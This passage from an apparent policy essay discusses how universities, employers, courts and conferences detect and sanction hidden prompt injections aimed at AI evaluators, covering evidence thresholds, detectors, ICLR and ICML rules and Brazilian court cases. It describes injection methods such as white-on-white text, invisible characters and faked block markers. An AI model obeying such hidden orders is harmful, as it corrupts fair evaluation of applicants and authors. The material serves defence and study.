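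YouTube's decision to remove videos without issuing strikes is also worth copying. Software could remove hidden text immediately, but no one would be accused until a person had checked the file.

Appeals would probably reveal even less than they do on YouTube, because a rejected applicant may never learn that their submission was flagged. Meta's method of rechecking samples does not depend on complaints, and an institution could extend it to submissions that its software did not flag, as Zhang and colleagues did with résumés.

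Institutions could borrow the half of Meta's policy that reserves automatic action for serious violations. An employer could act automatically only on text that plainly addresses the evaluator, and ignore a fragment of white-on-white decoration unless a person finds a reason to care about it. The other half, waiting for users to report minor violations, makes no sense for documents that only the institution reads.

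Outside review could work better for documents than it does for suspended accounts if the institution keeps the original file, the flag and the evaluator's report. The difficulty would be speed, because an employer would usually have hired somebody else before a review that took months was finished. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. In December 2025 a Czech photographer asked it to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that followed the rules, and Meta restored the picture in March.

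## How should an institution respond when an attempt fails?

An appeal can correct a wrong decision, but only after somebody has suffered from it. An institution can avoid some wrong decisions by working out in advance how sure it needs to be before it punishes anyone. That depends on how much harm it would do by punishing an innocent person and how much by letting a guilty one go unpunished. The second harm is smaller when the evaluator has resisted the attempt.

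### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be the probability that the person behind a flagged submission tried to manipulate the evaluator. If the institution punishes that person, there is a 1 − *p* chance that it has punished someone innocent, at a cost of C_false. If it does nothing, there is a chance *p* that it has let a real attempt pass, at a cost of C_miss. Punishment has the lower expected cost when

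(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss

which is the same as

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If acting against an innocent person is as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the institution should act when guilt is more likely than not. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If the first mistake is accordingly ten times as bad as the second (C_false = 10 × C_miss), the institution should act only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

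Only the ratio of the harms matters, so an institution can use any units it likes. Suppose a university assigns 20 units of harm to wrongly finding a student guilty, 4 to an undeserved grade, and 1 more to letting a cheat go unpunished, because that may encourage others. If the attempt swayed the evaluator, a miss does 5 units of harm, and the threshold is 20/25, or 80%. If the evaluator resisted, there is no undeserved grade, so a miss does only 1 unit of harm and the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 95%.

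So the university needs better evidence to punish a failed attempt than a successful one. The failed attempt may be just as wrong, but it does less harm, which makes the risk of punishing the wrong person harder to justify.

The conclusion weakens as deterrence becomes more important:

| Cost of encouraging others | Threshold if the evaluator was swayed | Threshold if it resisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
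| 5 | 69% | 80% |
| 20 | 45% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the outcome of the attempt hardly matters. Judge Spader, who handled the Connecticut case, seems to have reasoned this way. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes the judge's warning that without a sanction the behaviour "will without doubt continue to occur". But an institution shouldn't use deterrence to justify acting on weak evidence. The threat of punishment deters less if honest people get punished too, because honesty then offers less protection.

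The lower threshold for a swayed evaluator also applies only when the institution can't undo the result. A university can usually remove the hidden text, grade the essay again and withdraw the undeserved grade without blaming anyone. The only remaining harm from a miss is then that it encourages others, so the threshold goes back up to 95%. ICML was in a worse position in 2025 because it found hidden prompts in submissions after it had sent out acceptances.

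A detector's precision is easy to mistake for *p* in the formula, but precision is only the probability that the file contains an attempt, while *p* is the probability that this person is guilty. When both of Zhang and colleagues' résumé detectors agreed, the precision was probably above 97%, which seems to meet even the 95% threshold. But if there is a 10% chance that an agency added the text without telling the applicant, *p* drops to about 87%.

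Milder responses need less evidence because they do less harm to an innocent person. If a letter asking for an explanation does half a unit of harm to an innocent student, and letting an attempt pass does one unit of harm, the university can send the letter once *p* exceeds 33%. This suggests a graded response, in which each harsher step requires more evidence.

| Step | Cost to an innocent submitter | Evidence needed |
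|---|---|---|
| Remove hidden text and evaluate as normal | Almost none | None |
| Log the attempt | Small, if the log names nobody | A flag |
| Have a person compare the visible page with the extracted text | None | A flag |
| Ask the submitter | Worry and some time | Text that a person has confirmed |
| Decide on misconduct, apart from merit | Possibly a career | The threshold above |
| Allow an appeal | None | Any finding of misconduct |

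### Removing hidden text and fencing off the rest

The first step is to protect the verdict. *ResumeShield*, the free program that Barach released in September 2026, first cleans the text with three filters that keep only what a reader would see, remove invisible or disguised characters, and blank out phrases that look like orders to the evaluator. It then puts the remaining text inside a marked block, and the employer instructs the model to treat the block only as material to judge. Barach calls this channel separation. The program also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't fake the end of the block and then write as the employer.

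Barach tested the program on 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained a manipulation attempt. An attempt counted as successful if the simulated screener obeyed it, raised the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moved the verdict into the best category.

| Defence | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Blanking out apparent orders | 61.1% |
| Keeping only visible text | 33.3% |
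| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Marked block only | 0% |
| Filters and marked block | 0% |

The marked block's apparently complete success was almost guaranteed, because Barach had programmed the simulated screener to obey orders outside the block and never those inside it. A real model may ignore the markers, much as manipulation often worked on most of the graders that Li, Filippov and colleagues tested, despite protective instructions.

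Barach accepts that the success rate against a real model would be above zero, and expects only the ranking to carry over, with separation ahead of filtering. Even that is uncertain, because the ranking follows from the same programmed rule. The simulated screener followed every recognisable order that got past the filters, whereas a current frontier model would ignore many of them. With a real model, filtering might be the better defence, because it can remove orders before the model receives them.

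The program flagged 68 of the 72 attempts and none of the 32 clean résumés. The four it missed were visible to a human reader. Zero false alarms in only 32 résumés is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 9%. At that rate, if 1% of real résumés contained an attempt, about nine in ten flags would be wrong. The test résumés were also very short, averaging 462 characters, and the program can't yet read PDFs or word-processor files, the usual formats for essays and job applications.

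The most useful result may be that cleaning and checking a document took less than half a millisecond, so an employer has no reason to clean only flagged files. Cleaning every file also removes the hidden text that its detector misses.

Cleaning can occasionally damage innocent work. A paper about prompt injection may quote an attack as an example, and the filter for apparent instructions would blank out the quotation. *ResumeShield* leaves a mark wherever it blanks out text, so a reviewer could at least notice the gap. For papers on prompt injection, a conference would do better to remove only text that readers can't see.

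### Keeping a log

An institution that only cleans submitted files won't learn how often people try to manipulate its evaluator, and the evaluator may not report attempts unless asked. 404 Media's reporters uploaded the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When they asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT said it had noticed the text and ignored it. A model's account of its earlier reasoning may be inaccurate, but the exchange suggests that asking directly is an easy way to find attempts. The institution can ask about hidden instructions in every submission, using a separate run so that the answer can't affect the grade.

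Some courts already get such reports. Brazilian labour courts use an AI tool called Galileu, which detected a hidden prompt in a filing in the state of Bahia, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

A log should record the hidden text, how it was found and how the case ended, even when the author turned out to be innocent. It shouldn't record names until there is a finding of misconduct. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to collect the names of people found to have broken its rules and to share them with other conferences and journals that ask. This may be reasonable after a proper investigation. If an institution shared the names of people it had only flagged, a false alarm could put an innocent author under suspicion at other conferences.

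### Comparing the page with the text

The next step is for a person to look at the file, as Zhang and colleagues did with flagged résumés. The check is quick because the detector points to the passage. Checking an unflagged file takes much longer, since the reviewer has to compare all the extracted text with the page.

The comparison can rule out most technical errors. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a detector that looks for suspicious text that software can't read from an image of the page. The researchers ran it on all 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, and it flagged three, all false alarms. Anyone who opened the files could have seen that the image-reading software had failed to read letters from non-English alphabets in two of them, and that the authors had deliberately used very small type in the third.

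The researchers chose these papers because ICML had reported finding hidden prompts in its accepted submissions. Submitters may have removed the prompts before publication, or *PhantomLint* may have missed them, so the test is better evidence about false alarms than about recall.

People sometimes find hidden text without a detector. In Connecticut, someone at the court noticed that two of the plaintiff's filings had more white space than the rest.

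An institution can't tell from a file alone who put hidden text there, and the explanation may be innocent and ordinary. Lin describes traps for AI-written essays, which use white text to tell the AI to include words such as "Frankenstein" and "banana". If a lecturer hides such a trap in an assignment and a student pastes the question at the top of the essay, the student's file will contain a hidden prompt that the lecturer wrote.

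### Asking, deciding and appealing

In its first letter, the institution should show the submitter the text, say where it was, and ask how it got there. It shouldn't offer a lighter penalty for a confession, because an innocent person may accept. Guilty people sometimes confess without one. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the lawyer in the first prompt injection case at Brazil's Supreme Court admitted the strategy and blamed "anguish". The Connecticut plaintiff responded by hiding more text. In both cases, the judges got much better evidence of intent than the file could have given them.

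If the answer doesn't settle the matter, someone other than the grader should decide whether there was misconduct, and the grader shouldn't know about the inquiry. The outcome of the attempt can still affect who is responsible. ICLR's 2026 policy treats a hidden prompt that produces a favourable AI-written review as collusion, and holds both the author and the reviewer accountable. Merely inserting the prompt counts as attempted collusion by the author.

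A formal warning may be enough for a first offence. Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* recommends guidance and correction for first-time or inadvertent breaches of AI rules in general. A warning makes most sense where the rule is new or the text may have been included by accident, and is harder to justify for someone who clearly set out to deceive.

The appeal should go to someone who took no part in the original decision. In the Brazilian state of Paraíba, a judge fined a lawyer a total of about 32,800 reais and ordered letters to the bar association. The lawyer asked a higher judge to suspend the penalties, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). The higher judge refused, but the finding no longer depended on one person's reading of the file.

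### ICLR's rule about detectors

ICLR has tried a version of this approach at scale, though for a different problem. In November 2025, amid complaints about machine-written papers and reviews at its 2026 conference, the organisers announced that they would use detectors only to decide which papers area chairs should examine. Because detectors can be wrong, ICLR would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

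ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and more than 75,000 reviews. According to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026), the organisers applied the rule by telling the area chair when two detectors both classified a review as entirely machine-written. The area chair could take this into account when judging the review's quality.

For papers, a separate program looked up every reference in databases and on the web. It produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. An area chair checked the flagged references, then the program chairs checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference and let authors appeal.

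ICLR's organisers desk-rejected 779 papers, or 4% of submissions. This total includes papers rejected for other reasons, but they say fake references partly explain why it was higher than in earlier years. An institution can therefore require evidence and still penalise authors. An ICLR author accused of inventing a reference could disprove the charge by producing it. Later that year, NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers largely on a detector's scores, which nobody could check by reading the paper.

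The rule lets some offenders escape, because area chairs can't catch a machine-written paper that has no obvious mistakes. ICLR also gave no figures for appeals or mistaken flags, so outsiders can't tell how much the human checks improved on the program.

Hidden prompts suit this rule better than machine-written prose does, because the hidden text is itself concrete evidence that anyone can inspect.

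### The case for automatic rejection

All of these steps take time, and a conference run by volunteers may not want to spend it on people who probably cheated. It could announce that it will reject any submission with a hidden prompt, whoever wrote it and whether or not it worked. Such a rule is clear, takes little work to apply, and treats everyone equally, whereas an inquiry may favour people who write persuasive explanations or know the organisers.

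Some researchers want stricter rules. Zhu and colleagues would treat hidden instructions as seriously as plagiarism and require submission platforms to scan for them. ICML's 2026 rule goes furthest. It lets the conference reject every paper by any author of an offending paper. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say that group leaders could have all their papers rejected even if they knew nothing about the hidden instructions, and urge group leaders to work closely with all their co-authors.

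There is some merit in holding all of a paper's authors responsible for hidden text, because it gives them a reason to check the manuscript before submitting it. ICML's co-authors could not have checked a colleague's reviews in the same way, since those were confidential.

Rejecting every submission by an offending paper's authors can harm many people for one person's act. Suppose the paper has three authors, each with two other submissions, and each of those six submissions has two more authors who appear on no other paper. If ICML rejected everything, it would also reject those six papers, which include work by 12 people who had no connection to the offending paper. Those 12 could not have checked it, because they never had the file. If the flag was wrong, C_false would include all of their losses, so this rule, as the most damaging, would need the strongest evidence.

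ICML promises in its ethics rules to investigate suspected violations, and it doesn't reject papers automatically. It may impose the mass rejection but doesn't have to. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, likewise wrote that a detector's flag on a review "does not immediately mean policy violation".

An institution saves little by skipping the checks when a good detector flags only a few dozen files. It can keep most of the advantages of a strict rule by fixing the penalty in advance and applying it equally to everyone whose guilt it has established. It could also scan each file at upload and show the submitter any hidden text before accepting the file. An honest author could then remove text left over from a template, and a co-author might discover what a colleague had added. But a manipulator could upload versions until one passed,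 so the institution would have to limit the number of uploads.

### What to publish

Before anyone submits, the institution should publish whether it uses an AI evaluator, what counts as manipulation, what the penalties are and how to appeal. The Connecticut plaintiff's excuse was that he was auditing the court, which would have been less convincing if he could have looked up whether it uses AI to review filings. In the Brazilian Supreme Court case, Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI to write votes, according to Macia. The lawyer could have learned this beforehand from a published policy.

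Afterwards, the institution should publish the number of submissions, flags, confirmed attempts, wrong flags, penalties and successful appeals. ICML published many of these figures in its account of the 506 reviewers, along with the chance of a false accusation. ICLR's account is weaker because it leaves out the number of wrong flags, which honest authors would most like to see.

Institutions should take the same care when claiming that an evaluator resists manipulation. "Our evaluator has never been fooled" is weak evidence, because the institution may have missed successful attempts. Others can assess a specific test result, such as "None of 300 planted prompts changed a grade." If the test goes badly, the institution should fix or replace the evaluator before publishing the result, since people would otherwise learn that manipulation is worth trying.

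Publicity about attempts can also teach people to make them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that growing awareness of prompt injection caused the 2024 rise in résumés with hidden text, and that applicants later became more cautious as employers learned of the trick. They didn't test either explanation. If both are right, whether publicity encourages or discourages attempts depends on whether it covers the trick or its detection.

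Brazil's courts offer a messier example. In May 2026 a labour court in the state of Pará fined two lawyers (OECD, *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará*, 2026) 10% of the value of the claim (Elias, Matias Advogados, *Institutional AI and Sanctions*, 2026). Their hidden text was apparently meant to make the other side's AI write a weak defence. The Paraíba case followed in June, the Bahia case in July and the first Supreme Court case in September. On 1 October, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another defence lawyer 5,000 reais (Maia, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, 2026).

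The fines didn't end the practice, but nobody knows how many lawyers they discouraged. Some of the filings may have predated the news, and courts that had read about Pará were probably looking harder for hidden prompts. The judiciary of Minas Gerais, for instance, sent its judges a technical note on how to identify, punish and prevent them (CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026)).

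An institution can reduce the risk of imitation by withholding the wording of the prompts and the detector's exact settings. Keeping the whole method secret is harder to defend. According to The Transmitter, secrecy at NeurIPS left reviewers such as Sören Auer to suspect innocent authors. Zhang and colleagues released the code for both of their detectors, arguing that outside scrutiny improves detection more than it helps people evade it. They are probably right about hidden text, because a detector that compares the file with the visible page doesn't depend on secrecy.

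### A department with 5,000 essays

Suppose a university department grades 5,000 essays with an AI evaluator and scans the files afterwards. If its detector has the same false positive rate as *PhantomLint*, 0.092%, the department should expect about five false alarms. That rate is based on only three errors on research papers, so the number of false alarms on essays could easily be twice as high.

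In this invented case, the detector flags nine essays. A lecturer spends ten minutes on each, an hour and a half in total. Five of the flags are software errors. A sixth essay contains a trap from the department's own assignment sheet, which the student had pasted in with the question. The other three contain hidden requests for a high mark.

The department removes the hidden text from those three essays and grades both versions several times. The averages differ by no more than chance would explain, so the evaluator seems to have resisted the manipulation, and the department keeps the original grades. If the grader had been as easy to sway as GPT-4o mini was in the tests by Wanjura and colleagues, the department might have had to replace inflated grades with those given to the clean versions.

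It writes to the three students, shows them the text and gives them two weeks to reply. The first admits adding it. The second used a proofreading service and produces two files, a draft without the text and the version the service returned, which contains it. The third denies everything, but the essay's editing history shows the text appearing the night before the deadline, in a session on the student's own account. The panel puts the probability of guilt at 90%, allowing for the chance that a flatmate used the laptop.

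Under the university's original harm ratings, the threshold for a resisted attempt is 95%, so the panel penalises the first student, clears the second, and makes no finding against the third. If the evaluator had been swayed and the grade had been impossible to correct, the threshold would have been 80%, and the panel would have found the third student guilty on the same evidence. It would have done the same if the university had rated the harm of encouraging others at 5 units instead of 1. How heavily to weigh that harm is a value judgment that the evidence can't settle, so the university should make it before anyone knows which student it will affect.

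An automatic zero for every flagged essay would have punished nine students, of whom at least six and probably seven were innocent. The graded response took a morning of checking, three letters and a panel meeting.

The department's response did nothing about attempts the detector missed. The department depends on the evaluator to resist those, and it can test that resistance by planting prompts in old essays. Next year it can also remove invisible text from every essay before grading.

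The department then tells its students that it scanned 5,000 essays, investigated nine flags, cleared six by checking the files, questioned three students and penalised one. With numbers this small, it should leave out the course and the dates, or classmates may identify the two who were questioned but not penalised.
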